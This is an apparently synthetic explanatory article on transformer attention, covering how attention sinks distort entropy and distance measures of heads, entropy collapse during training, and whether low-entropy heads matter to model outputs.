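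These accounts are largely compatible. Softmax forces a head to put unused attention somewhere, the causal mask makes the first position easy to find, and the benefit may be less mixing. Researchers disagree more about whether a sink on a token is necessary. Peng and colleagues report that models trained to form the sink earlier perform better than standard ones, but about as well as models with gated attention, which can turn heads off in another way. Together with the sigmoid results, this suggests that models benefit from being able to turn a head off, and that a sink is one way to do it.

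### Splitting entropy into a sink part and a content part

To see what a sink does to entropy, let s be the sink mass, the share of the row that goes to the sink. Remove the sink and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. The result is the content distribution, with weights πⱼ. The original weight of content token j is then (1 − s)πⱼ, so the entropy of the full row is

H = −s ln s − Σⱼ (1 − s)πⱼ ln[(1 − s)πⱼ]

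The logarithm of the product splits into ln(1 − s) + ln πⱼ. Since the πⱼ sum to one, this gives

H = H_b(s) + (1 − s) H(π)

where H_b(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s). The first term is the entropy of the split between the sink and everything else, and it is never more than 0.69 nats. The second is the entropy of the content distribution, reduced in proportion to the attention that the sink takes.

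Suppose a head spreads its content attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, so H(π) is 6.91 nats. With a sink mass of 0.1, the entropy of the row is 6.54 nats, an effective support of about 690 tokens. With a sink mass of 0.9, it is 1.02 nats, an effective support of under 3 tokens, even though the content distribution is still uniform.

A low entropy can therefore describe very different heads:

| Sink mass | Where the rest of the attention goes | Entropy of the row | Content entropy |
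|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Evenly over 1,000 tokens | 1.02 | 6.91 |
| 0.5 | Evenly over 2 tokens | 1.04 | 0.69 |
| 0 | Evenly over 3 tokens | 1.10 | 1.10 |

A sink can raise or lower a head's entropy. For a given content distribution π, entropy rises with the sink mass s until s reaches 1/(1 + exp(H(π))), then falls. For the head that attends to 1,000 tokens, the turning point is 0.001, so in practice a stronger sink always makes the head look more focused. For a head that attends to only one content token, the turning point is 0.5. Its entropy rises from 0 to 0.69 nats as the sink mass grows from 0 to that point, which makes the head look slightly more diffuse.

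The identity applies to single rows, so the result can be wrong if a head's average sink mass is used instead. Suppose a head puts all its attention on the sink for half its queries and none for the other half. Its average sink mass is 0.5, which gives H_b(0.5) = 0.69 nats, but the split between the sink and the other tokens has zero entropy in every row. Calculating both terms for each row and then averaging them avoids this error.

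Sinks also complicate comparisons between models. Sink heads are more common in the larger Llama 3.1 models, so average entropy could fall with size even if the content distributions were the same. It is also hard to sort heads by first-token mass and total entropy, because the two scores overlap. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the sink and the rest on 1,000 other tokens, its entropy can't exceed 1.02 nats, so the low score adds no evidence that the head is selective.

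### The same split for distance

Distance is linear in the weights, so it splits more simply. The first token is i − 1 tokens away from a query at position i, which gives

D = s(i − 1) + (1 − s) D_content

where D_content is the mean distance under the content distribution. Take a previous-token head at position 1,001 that gives 80% of its attention to the first token. Its distance is 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 1, or about 800 tokens, although the only content it attends to is one token away. A head that attended evenly to all available tokens would have a distance of 500 at this position.

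No available token is farther away than the first one, so a sink there can only raise the distance. If the sink takes more than half of the attention, the head's distance exceeds the uniform baseline however the head distributes the rest. The effect also grows with text length. The same previous-token head has a distance of about 80 tokens at position 101 and about 8,000 at position 10,001, so it could easily be mistaken for a head that uses longer contexts.

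Plotting entropy and distance together doesn't remove the distortion. The previous-token head in this example has an entropy of 0.50 nats and a distance of 800 tokens. These are plausible values for a head that retrieves specific words from far back in the text, like the one Vig and Belinkov found in GPT-2 small after leaving out the first token.

### Verdicts that change when the sink is dropped

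Keeping or dropping the sink can even reverse the order of two rows. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, a preprint from August, give this example with one sink and two content tokens:

| Row | Sink | Token A | Token B | Entropy with the sink | Entropy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.233 | 0.693 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.4995 | 0.0005 | 0.697 | 0.008 |

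P looks more focused than Q when the sink is included, because 95% of P's attention goes to the sink. But P splits the rest of its attention evenly between the other two tokens, while Q gives almost all of the rest to A.

In plots of entropy against depth, whether attention appears to "narrow" or "broaden" from one layer to the next can depend on how the researcher treated the sink. Papamichalis and Ruane measured ten models: GPT-2 small, five Pythia models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, two Llama 3.2 models and one vision transformer. Total entropy and content entropy moved in opposite directions in 9% to 47% of the steps between consecutive layers. In the smaller Llama model, this happened at 7 of the 15 steps.

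They also studied comparisons between heads, which researchers use to find similar heads and sort them into groups. Their example again has one sink and two content tokens:

| Row | Sink | Token A | Token B | Token A without the sink | Token B without the sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| q | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| r | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

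With the sink included, p and r look most alike, at a straight-line distance of 0.08, compared with 0.26 between p and q. But p and r share only the sink, and their content preferences are opposite. p and q become identical when the sink is removed.

Papamichalis and Ruane drew 50,000 sets of three heads from each model and used three common similarity measures to judge which of two heads was closer to the third. Dropping the sink changed between 17% and 47% of the answers. A rate of 50% would mean that the answers with and without the sink were unrelated. The vision transformer had the lowest rates (17% to 23%) and the Llama models the highest (44% to 47%).

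Two details of the method affect these figures. The researchers summarised each head with a geometric average of its rows, which exaggerates a sink that all the rows share. With ordinary averages, the rates for most models were a little lower, but the range was almost the same (18% to 45%). For language models, the researchers also used only the attention to the first 64 tokens, rescaled to sum to one. In three models checked with windows of 32 to 128 tokens, the windows held about 50% to 70% of the full row's attention. The reported sink mass of 0.84 for the smaller Llama model therefore corresponds to roughly 0.5 to 0.6 of all attention. Changing the window size changed the reversal rate by only about two percentage points.

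Papamichalis and Ruane propose the Aitchison distance as an alternative, which compares the logarithms of ratios between weights. Its square splits exactly into a sink term and a content term, so the content term is the same whether or not a researcher drops the sink first. Dropping the sink and using an ordinary similarity measure ranked pairs of heads in nearly the same order, with correlations of about 0.96 or higher, but often gave a head a different nearest neighbour. The treatment of the sink thus seems to matter more than the choice of similarity measure, except in fine comparisons.

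### Is the separator group in BERT an artefact?

Papamichalis and Ruane also revisited the 2019 study by Clark and colleagues, who had grouped BERT's heads by the similarity of their attention. BERT is an older language model without a causal mask, and each text it processes has a classification token at the start and a separator token at the end. In the new analysis, 68 of BERT's 144 heads gave most of their attention to the separator and another 12 gave most of it to the classification token.

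With these tokens included, the clustering algorithm put nearly all the separator heads in one group. The overlap between that group and the 68 heads was 0.87 to 0.92, where 1 means identical. Without the two tokens, the overlap fell to between 0.46 and 0.49. Putting all 144 heads in a single group would give about the same overlap, since 68/144 is 0.47. The groupings with and without the sinks agreed hardly more than chance would predict.

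Papamichalis and Ruane call the separator group an artefact of keeping the sink. That is a little strong, because the 68 heads do give most of their attention to the separator, which may mean that they are often dormant on the same texts. But this doesn't show that they do similar things when they are active, so the group could easily mislead someone looking for heads with related functions.

### Keep the sink, drop it, or report both parts?

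Total entropy describes how a head distributes all its attention, while content entropy covers only the attention outside the sink. Both can be useful, but a paper has to state which one it reports. Sink mass and content entropy together are more informative than total entropy, because they distinguish a head that attends to few tokens from a head with a strong sink.

Dropping the sink and rescaling the remaining weights makes a dormant head's content distribution look as important as any other row, even though those weights hardly affect the output. Suppose a head is dormant on 90% of its queries, giving 99% of its attention to the sink and spreading the last 1% evenly over 1,000 tokens. On the other 10% of queries, it attends to a single content token.

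| Method | Mean entropy in nats | Effective support |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the sink | 0.11 | 1.1 tokens |
| Drop the sink and count all queries equally | 6.22 | 500 tokens |
| Drop the sink and weight each query by 1 − s | 0.57 | 1.8 tokens |

When active, this head is as selective as possible. Dropping the sink and averaging over all queries makes it look extremely diffuse, because the dormant rows outnumber the active ones. Weighting each query by the attention that doesn't go to the sink largely corrects this. Vig and Belinkov filtered out queries that put over 90% of their attention on the first token for the same purpose. Their filter would give this head an entropy of exactly zero, but its strict cut-off keeps a query with 89% on the first token and drops one with 91%.

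The same weighting works for content distance. With either measure, showing how sink mass varies across queries helps, since an average of 0.9 could mean that a head is mostly dormant on every query or that it is fully active on one query in ten. Profiles should also cover several kinds of text. Otherwise a head like the one in Llama 2 may appear permanently dormant only because the sample contains no code.

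Even 1 − s is only a rough guide to how active a head is, because it doesn't account for the lengths of the content tokens' value vectors. It also treats attention to the first token as carrying no information. If a text starts with an ordinary word instead of a marker, a head may sometimes attend to that word for its meaning, and you can't tell from the attention weights alone when this happens.

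### Sinks that aren't the first token

Researchers who drop only the first token can miss other sinks. Guo and colleagues found that full stops also acted as sinks in OLMo, and note that punctuation can do so in Llama 2. If a head gives 50% of its attention to the first token and 30% to a full stop, dropping the first token leaves the full stop with 60% of the remaining attention. The head will look focused, and its distance will mostly reflect how far back the full stop is. In sentences of 20 tokens, the previous full stop is about 10 tokens back on average, so the head could seem to gather information from its own sentence.

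Sinks can also move when the training method changes. Gu and colleagues trained one small model on texts whose first two tokens were random. The second token became the main sink, with 14% of heads giving it more than 30% of their attention, compared with 2% for the first. When they put the same token in second or third place in every training text, the sink moved to that token. Sinks can also disappear. When a text repeated a single token, no head in Llama 3 8B met their threshold for a sink, because every position had the same vector and attention no longer favoured the first.

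It is therefore better to look for sinks than to assume where they are. One method is to calculate the average attention that each token receives from the queries that can attend to it, then check whether the most attended tokens have small value vectors. With several sinks of masses s₁, s₂ and so on, the content mass is c = 1 − s₁ − s₂ − …, and the identity becomes

H = H(s₁, s₂, …, c) + c H(π)

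Deciding which tokens count as sinks is still a matter of judgement. Papamichalis and Ruane compared dropping only the first token with dropping the first four. The choice changed between 1% and 21% of their head comparisons under one common similarity measure, and between 1% and 18% under the content part of their own measure.

A sink's effect on attention distance depends on its position. In a 128-token text without a causal mask, a head that attends only to a separator at the end has an average distance of 63.5 tokens, compared with 42.7 for a uniform head. In a vision transformer, the sink's position can vary from image to image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) describes tokens with unusually large vectors that tend to form in background patches with little detail and attract attention from the rest of the image. They may explain why Walmer and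 colleagues saw many heads attend to seemingly arbitrary patches.

On a 14 by 14 grid, the average distance of attention to sink patches can be 7.3 patches, the same as for uniform attention. A head that gives 60% of its attention to sink patches and the rest to neighbouring patches then has an attention distance of 4.8 patches, so a local head can look fairly global.

Darcet and colleagues added extra tokens called registers to the input, which take over this role from the patches. Guo and colleagues point out that such tokens still behave like sinks, so adding them moves the sink instead of removing it. Registers have no position in the picture, so researchers have to leave them out of the distance calculation and rescale the remaining attention weights, as they do with the classification token. The head in this example would then have a distance of 1 patch. A model with registers can thus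 look much more local than one without, even if its heads attend to the content of the picture in the same way.

### Models that don't need a sink in the text

Language models have the same comparison problem if they have a learned sink outside the text, like the extra key in Gu and colleagues' experiment. With a score of bᵢ for that key, the weight on token j becomes

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(bᵢ) + Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ))

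The weights on real tokens now sum to less than one, and the missing part is the sink mass. Since the extra key has no position, it also has no distance. The previous-token head at position 1,001, with 80% of its attention on a sink, gives three different sets of values:

| Treatment of the sink | Distance in tokens | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| The sink is the first token, and the researcher keeps it | 800 | 0.50 |
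| The sink is outside the text, and the researcher uses the remaining weights as they are | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| The researcher drops the sink and rescales the rest | 1 | 0 |

Only the last row describes a previous-token head correctly. The middle row uses weights that sum to 0.2, so its values aren't a proper mean distance or entropy. This mistake is easy to overlook when software returns attention weights only for real tokens. Checking whether each row of attention weights sums to one will catch it.

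Sigmoid attention without rescaling also produces rows whose weights have no fixed total. Researchers can rescale the rows to calculate entropy and distance, but they should report the original total too, because a very small total may mean that the head contributes almost nothing to the output.

Gated attention keeps the softmax and multiplies the head's output by a gate, a learned factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. A gate near zero silences the head, which makes a sink less necessary. The rows still sum to one, and both measures apply without any correction for a sink. However, a high sink mass suggests that a head in a standard model is dormant, whereas a silent head in a gated model can have any attention pattern, even a sharp, long-range one. The average gate value is therefore worth reporting alongside entropy and distance, and weighting each query by its gate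 serves the same purpose as weighting by 1 − s.

Peng and colleagues note that in models that alternate between sliding-window and full attention, only the full-attention layers have a sink on the first token. Attention distance is higher in those layers both because they can attend further back and because the sink is far away. Removing the sink from both kinds of layer shows how much of the difference between them comes from attention to content.

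## Does falling entropy during training mean that heads become more selective?

Attention entropy often falls during training. This can happen because heads are learning what to attend to, but entropy also falls when an attention sink grows, and in some runs it drops to nearly zero as training fails. The curve of mean entropy looks much the same in all these cases.

### Entropy collapse as a warning sign

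In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) monitored training runs using row entropy averaged over queries, heads and examples. Very low values, which they named entropy collapse, tended to come with slow progress, swings in the loss or divergence, where the loss grows out of control. When they doubled the learning rate of a well-tuned vision transformer, its attention entropy fell to nearly zero and training diverged.

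They also proved how low the entropy can go for weights of a given size. Let σ be the spectral norm of the combined query and key matrices times the spectral norm of XXᵀ, where X holds the token vectors. (The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.) The lowest entropy occurs when one key has a high score and the other T − 1 keys share a lower one. In that row, each of the other keys has at least β = exp(−σ√(T/(T − 1))) times the weight of the top key, which gives the bound

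H ≥ ln(1 + (T − 1)β) + σ√(T(T − 1)) β / (1 + (T − 1)β)

With 197 tokens, the maximum entropy is 5.28 nats. The lower bound is about the same for σ = 1, but falls to 3.67 nats for σ = 5 and 0.09 for σ = 10. Collapse therefore becomes possible quite suddenly as the weights grow, but it isn't inevitable, because a head with large weights can still give every key the same score.

Their remedy, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix W by

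Ŵ = (γ / ‖W‖) W

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm and γ is a single learned number that starts at 1. The size of the matrix can then change only through γ, which keeps it from growing too fast. The learned γ matters. Without it, a vision transformer trained stably but reached only 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.2% with σReparam.

Zhai and colleagues tested stability by varying the learning rate, the batch size and the warmup (a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training). The standard vision transformer diverged in seven of the eight combinations. With σReparam and without the usual layer normalisation, it converged in all eight, with an average accuracy of 81.4%.

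They also trained translation models of increasing depth, three times each. Post-LN is the original transformer design, which normalises after each block, and DeepNorm is a variant for very deep models. The table shows how many of the three runs failed.

| Layers in encoder and in decoder | Post-LN | Post-LN with σReparam | DeepNorm | DeepNorm with σReparam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
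| 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

More stable training didn't always produce better translations. At 100 layers, the one DeepNorm run that trained successfully scored 29.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, while the three runs with σReparam averaged 28.0. The deepest post-LN models had vanishing gradients as well as entropy collapse.

### Does low entropy cause the instability?

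Zhai and colleagues wrote that they couldn't tell whether entropy collapse causes instability. σReparam doesn't settle the question, since it changes every linear layer, not only those in attention.

In their most direct test, they changed only the attention scores, multiplying them all by ten partway through training a vision transformer. When they did this at epoch 10, during warmup, entropy dropped to nearly zero and training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, although its final accuracy was lower. A sudden drop in entropy can evidently destabilise a model early in training. But multiplying the scores by ten also changes every head's output and gradients at once, so we can't infer much from this result about a gradual fall.

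Attention entropy also falls gradually in healthy runs. With σReparam, the vision transformer's entropy stayed higher than in the comparison runs but still decreased steadily throughout training.

Later work distinguishes harmless from harmful low entropy. In *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup*, Qi, He and colleagues (2025) found attention matrices with almost zero entropy both in models that crashed and in models that trained normally. In the models that trained normally, the matrix was close to the identity, so each token attended mostly to itself. They call this benign collapse. In the crashed models, the matrix was sparse and low-rank, which they call malignant collapse.

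If every row of the attention matrix puts all its weight on one key, the matrix's rank equals the number of different keys that receive attention. With 196 patches, a head in which each patch attends only to itself has rank 196, and a head in which every patch attends to the same patch has rank 1. Both heads have zero row entropy, but their attention distances differ.

Qi and colleagues attribute malignant collapse to the combined query-key matrix. In a vision transformer that crashed, this matrix's spectral norm rose slowly, then jumped to around 200,000. Nearly all of the matrix's strength lay in fewer than 10 directions, whereas in a successful model it was spread over all of them. They therefore capped each update at a small fraction of the size of the matrix it changed. With the cap, a Base vision transformer reached 80.6% accuracy without warmup, versus 80.2% for the usual method with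 warmup. Their models trained with neither warmup nor the cap crashed. Because the cap applies to every weight matrix, this result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't show that the query-key weights in particular are responsible.

A low-rank attention matrix isn't a reliable sign that a language model's training has failed. A head that puts nearly all its attention on the first token has a matrix close to rank 1, and the largest Llama 3.1 model has many such heads even though it trained successfully.

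Hong and Lee's 2025 paper *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse and Instability in Transformers* attributes the collapse more to the softmax, because its output depends strongly on the variance of the scores. For n normally distributed scores with a moderate variance v, the entropy is about ln n − v/2. With 1,000 keys, raising the variance from 1 to 4 lowers the entropy from about 6.4 to 4.9 nats. Hong and Lee report that attention methods that control this variance, or are insensitive to it, prevent collapse and make training more stable. They say the collapse ultimately causes the instability, whereas Qi and colleagues trace both to the weights.

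The two explanations are partly compatible, since large query-key weights tend to produce scores with high variance. It is still unclear whether concentrated attention then does damage of its own. A sudden drop in entropy to near zero during training is a good reason to check the loss and the weight norms, but a slow decline is not alarming by itself.

### How much of the fall comes from the sink?

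Papamichalis and Ruane used the entropy identity to study the fall in entropy in five Pythia models, language models with public checkpoints from different stages of training. For the 160M-parameter model, they list ten checkpoints between step 512 and step 143,000. They ran each checkpoint on 256 held-out texts. For every model, they compared the first checkpoint with the one that had the lowest mean entropy, so their figures describe the largest fall, which may differ from the change over all of training.

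They apportioned the fall by comparing the change in content entropy with the change in total entropy:

share not due to content entropy = 1 − ΔH(π)/ΔH

In the 410M model, total entropy fell by 2.11 nats, from 3.63 to 1.52, while content entropy fell by about 0.6. They credit the rest of the drop, about 70% of it, to the growth of the sink. In the table, the falls in content entropy are calculated from the other figures, and the last column gives the sink mass at the end of training.

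| Parameters | Fall in total entropy | Fall in content entropy | Share credited to the sink | Final sink mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.78 | 0.55 | 30% | 0.08 |
| 160M | 1.55 | 0.73 | 53% | 0.28 |
| 410M | 2.11 | 0.63 | 70% | 0.52 |
| 1B | 1.58 | 0.07 | 95% | 0.59 |
| 1.4B | 2.01 | 0.42 | 79% | 0.64 |

Papamichalis and Ruane summarise this by saying that most of the entropy collapse is sink growth. That is true of the three largest models, barely true of the 160M model, and not true of the smallest, at 70M. Sink growth's share of the fall is low at 70M mainly because total entropy fell so little. Content entropy fell less there than at 160M or 410M.

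The share rises with size up to 1B and then drops. With only one training run at each size, we can't tell whether the 95% or the 79% is the unusual value. The results suggest that a large fall in entropy may involve little sharpening, but we can't use them to predict what will happen in larger models or other model families. Papamichalis and Ruane didn't have the computing budget to repeat the analysis on a second family.

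The share also divides the fall only roughly, because the identity weights content entropy by 1 − s. Suppose a row's sink mass rises from 0.1 to 0.6 while its content entropy falls from 4.0 to 3.5 nats. Its total entropy falls from 3.93 to 2.07 nats. By the formula, the sink accounts for 73% of this fall. If we instead change one quantity at a time, the sink accounts for 89% when sink mass changes first and 76% when content entropy changes first. No single percentage is correct, because the two changes interact.

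The paper's appendix splits the total entropy exactly into two terms. The first, H_b(s), is the entropy of the choice between sink and content, and it rose by 0.18 to 0.29 nats in all five models. The second, (1 − s)H(π), therefore fell by more than the total entropy did. Saying that this content term accounts for the whole fall would be accurate but could mislead, because the term shrinks whenever attention shifts from content to the sink, even if the content distribution π stays the same.

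The percentages come from an exploratory analysis. Papamichalis and Ruane had predicted in advance that a different content measure, based on the logarithms of the weights, would stay roughly flat while entropy fell. That measure changed by 57%, 72% and 85% in the three smallest models, so they reported that the prediction was not confirmed. The logarithmic measure responds strongly to changes among very small weights, and these changes hardly affect entropy. Content attention therefore changed in these models in ways that content entropy only partly captures.

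The choice of keys may also hide some sharpening. For the 160M model, the queries were at positions 64 to 127 and the keys at positions 0 to 63, so the analysis included the previous token for only one of the 64 queries. If a head learned to attend to the previous token, the analysis would miss most of that change.

### Does softmax push entropy down by itself?

Attention can become concentrated even when the task doesn't require it. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) studies a very simple model of a head with one query, a learned score aᵢ for each key and a learned value vector vᵢ. The head outputs the sum of the value vectors weighted by sᵢ, the softmax of the scores. Training rewards an output that points in a target direction b.

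Let uᵢ = vᵢ · b, which measures how useful key i's value vector is. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the two quantities change as follows:

duᵢ/dt = γ ‖b‖² sᵢ

daᵢ/dt = γ sᵢ (uᵢ − Σⱼ sⱼuⱼ)

Here γ is a positive number that shrinks as the loss falls. By the first equation, value vectors that get more attention improve faster. By the second, a key's score rises if its value vector is more useful than the weighted average and falls if it is less useful. Together, these two effects make a small lead in attention grow.

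Varre and colleagues proved that when attention scores start out equal and training uses the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification, attention converges to a single key. This is the key whose value vector was most useful at the start, which depends on the random initial weights. Spreading attention evenly could also have brought the loss to zero. The guaranteed rate of convergence is slow because it depends on the logarithm of training time. With a squared-error loss, the gradient fades sooner and attention concentrates only partly.

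This happens only when both the scores and the value vectors are learned. The normalisation matters too, because one key can gain weight only if others lose it. The researchers didn't see the same effect when they replaced the softmax with a sigmoid and left the weights unnormalised.

Unlike in this model, the scores in real heads come from shared query and key matrices, and different tokens pull their value vectors in different directions. The model also has the winner's value vector grow, whereas the attention sinks that Gu and colleagues and Guo and colleagues studied have unusually small value vectors. The theorem seems to describe how a head comes to rely on one informative token better than it describes how a sink forms.

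Varre and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers on an induction task. Each text was a series of random tokens followed by a pair of tokens that the model could predict by copying from earlier in the text. At the random positions there was nothing useful to copy, so a head could spread its attention evenly or concentrate it. The researchers counted a second-layer head as a sink head if it gave the first token over 90% of its attention at these positions.

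In a comparison of softmax with five other attention functions, each with and without normalisation, sink heads were consistently more common with functions whose weights are positive and sum to one than with the same functions without normalisation or with functions that allow negative weights. Similarly, of two language models with 7 billion parameters, matched in settings and computation, the one with softmax attention put a much larger share of each attention row on a single token than the one with sigmoid attention.

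In a third experiment, every token revealed the correct label, so any pattern of attention could solve the task. Changing one token still often reversed the answer of a single-head softmax model, as one would expect if the model relied on very few tokens. This happened less often in models with more heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

Low entropy is therefore weak evidence that a head has learned a skill. In the induction task, a head can have low entropy at every position, even though it uses the skill only at positions where there is something to copy. An induction score measured at those positions would be better evidence. Retraining from different random weights would also help. If attention settles on different tokens each time and performance stays the same, the task didn't require attention to those particular tokens.

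### How to read an entropy curve

For a single row, the change in entropy between two checkpoints splits exactly into a sink part and a content part. Write s̄ and H̄(π) for the averages of the starting and final values. Then

ΔH = [ΔH_b(s) − H̄(π) Δs] + (1 − s̄) ΔH(π)

The bracket is the sink part and the last term is the content part. In the example where the sink mass rose from 0.1 to 0.6, the sink part accounts for 82% of the fall in entropy, which is between the 76% and 89% obtained by changing one quantity at a time. This split is still a convention, but it treats the start and the end alike. Researchers can apply it to every row, using the same texts at each checkpoint, and then average the results within each head.

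Three causes of a falling or flat curve leave different traces:

| What happens | Sink mass | Content entropy | Spread between heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sink grows | Rises | Stays about the same | Can rise or fall |
| Heads attend to content more sharply | Stays about the same | Falls in most heads | Can rise or fall |
| Heads move in opposite directions | Can change either way | Falls in some heads and rises in others | Usually rises |

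The steepness of the entropy curve doesn't distinguish a growing sink from more selective content attention. In one simulation by Papamichalis and Ruane, the sink mass rose from 0.06 to 0.85 while the spread of content attention stayed fixed, and mean entropy fell from 2.71 to 0.82 nats. In another, content attention became far more concentrated while the sink shrank from 0.70 to 0.05, and mean entropy fell only from 1.73 to 1.27 nats.

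A flat curve can hide just as much. Take a layer with two heads and no sink, where each head spreads its attention evenly over some number of tokens:

| Checkpoint | Head A attends to | Head B attends to | Entropy of A | Entropy of B | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30 tokens | 30 tokens | 3.40 | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| Middle | 10 tokens | 90 tokens | 2.30 | 4.50 | 3.40 |
| Late | 3 tokens | 300 tokens | 1.10 | 5.70 | 3.40 |

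Head A becomes ten times as selective and head B ten times as broad, but the layer's mean entropy doesn't change. A plot with one line per head would show both changes.

Splitting the averages into sink and content doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose head B also develops a sink with a mass of 0.9 and spreads only the remaining attention over its 300 tokens. Its total entropy is then 0.90 nats, and the layer's mean falls from 3.40 to 1.00. Mean content entropy is still 3.40, so the formula Papamichalis and Ruane used would attribute the whole fall to the sink. But 48% of the fall comes from sharper attention in head A, which has no sink.

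The 1B Pythia model could contain a mixture like this, since a change of 0.07 nats in mean content entropy is compatible with large changes in individual heads. Plotting content entropy separately for each head would show whether it does. This is easy within one training run because each head keeps its position in the model across checkpoints. Between runs with different random initial weights, heads in the same position may not correspond, so comparing runs requires matching heads by what they do.

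## Do the two numbers show which heads matter to the output?

Attention entropy and attention distance describe where a head attends. How much the head changes the model's output also depends on the value vectors it collects and on how later layers use the result. Researchers have found by ablation that heads with almost the same entropy can differ greatly in importance. Entropy does predict some things, such as whether a language model's answer is correct, but those results are for whole answers or whole models, so we can't use them to rank single heads.

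### Attention weight is not contribution

The layer multiplies a head's weighted sum of value vectors by a learned output matrix W:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W vⱼ

The contribution of key j is aᵢⱼ W vⱼ, so it depends on the length of W vⱼ as much as on the weight. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the previous token and 10% to a token 100 positions back, but the distant token has a much longer vector:

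| Key | Attention weight | Length of W v | Length of contribution | Share of total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 15% |
| Token 100 back | 0.1 | 5 | 0.50 | 85% |

The attention distance is 10.9 tokens, but it rises to 84.9 tokens if we use the shares in the last column as weights. The entropy changes much less, from 0.33 to 0.43 nats, because both distributions are concentrated, though on different tokens.

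Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues proposed measuring contributions by their lengths in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). They found that special tokens often behave like attention sinks, receiving a lot of attention but contributing little. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, rescaled the lengths to sum to one:

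wᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ ‖W vⱼ‖ / Σₖ aᵢₖ ‖W vₖ‖

The usual formulas for entropy and distance apply to these weights. The weights are also small for sinks with short vectors, so a researcher doesn't have to find and remove those sinks first.

However, lengths leave out direction. If a head attends equally to two keys with opposite vectors, each key has a share of 50%, but the contributions cancel and the output is zero. The rescaling also hides the total length, so a head whose contributions are all tiny can have the same shares as a head that changes the output a great deal. The total is therefore worth reporting too. Even a long output vector may have no effect if later layers don't use it.

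### Different attention rows, same output

A head can produce the same output from very different attention rows. Take three keys whose value vectors have only one coordinate. Their values are 1, 3 and 2, and they lie 3, 2 and 1 tokens before the query. All these rows give an output of 2:

| Weight on value 1 | Weight on value 3 | Weight on value 2 | Entropy in nats | Distance in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
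| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 2.5 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.10 | 2 |

Brunner, Liu and colleagues showed in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2020) that this always happens when the sequence is long enough compared with the value vectors. For a row with n keys and value vectors of d coordinates, a change δⱼ in the weights leaves the output unchanged if

Σⱼ δⱼ vⱼ = 0 and Σⱼ δⱼ = 0

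The first condition is d equations, one per coordinate, and the second is a single equation that keeps the weights summing to one. With n unknowns, at least n − d − 1 independent directions of change satisfy both. For 1,024 keys and 64 coordinates, that is at least 959 directions. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive.

Attention rows with very different entropies can produce the same output. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of vectors with d coordinates is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them. Suppose a head attends uniformly over 1,024 keys, which gives an entropy of 6.93 nats, and its value vectors have 64 coordinates. Some row that attends to at most 65 of those keys gives exactly the same output, and its entropy is at most 4.17 nats.

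Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output and studying the remainder, which they called effective attention. Effective attention can contain negative weights, so computing its entropy requires a conversion like those for Cog and differential attention.

A trained head can't produce most of the alternative rows, which weakens the objection from non-uniqueness. If the keys are fixed, the row depends only on the query vector, which typically has as many coordinates as a value vector. Changing the query can therefore produce only a small part of the possible rows. The result shows that other rows could give the same output, but not that the model could easily have used one of them.

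Experiments on trained models raised similar doubts. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review of research on ablating heads, describes two studies from 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that very different attention weights could give the same predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing the most attended tokens often had little effect. Both studies mainly tested text classifiers built on recurrent networks, so their numerical results don't carry over directly to transformer heads.

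### Do focused heads matter more?

The best-known evidence that focused heads are important comes from *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), in which Voita, Talbot and colleagues studied translation models. They defined a head's confidence as the largest weight in each attention row, averaged over tokens, excluding attention to the end-of-sentence symbol. They measured importance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network and assigns each head a share of it.

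Confident heads tended to be important, but the most important head in the first layer was a clear exception. It attended to rare words and had low confidence, so keeping only the confident heads would have removed it.

Confidence is related to entropy but doesn't determine it. In a row with 30 keys and a largest weight of 0.8, the entropy can be anywhere from 0.50 to 1.17 nats, depending on how the remaining 20% is spread. Relevance propagation describes a trained network without intervening in it, so the agreement between confidence and relevance is only a correlation. Voita and colleagues did intervene in another experiment, where they trained a model to switch off as many heads as possible. It lost only 0.15 BLEU points after switching off 38 of its 48 encoder heads, and heads with recognisable roles were switched off last.

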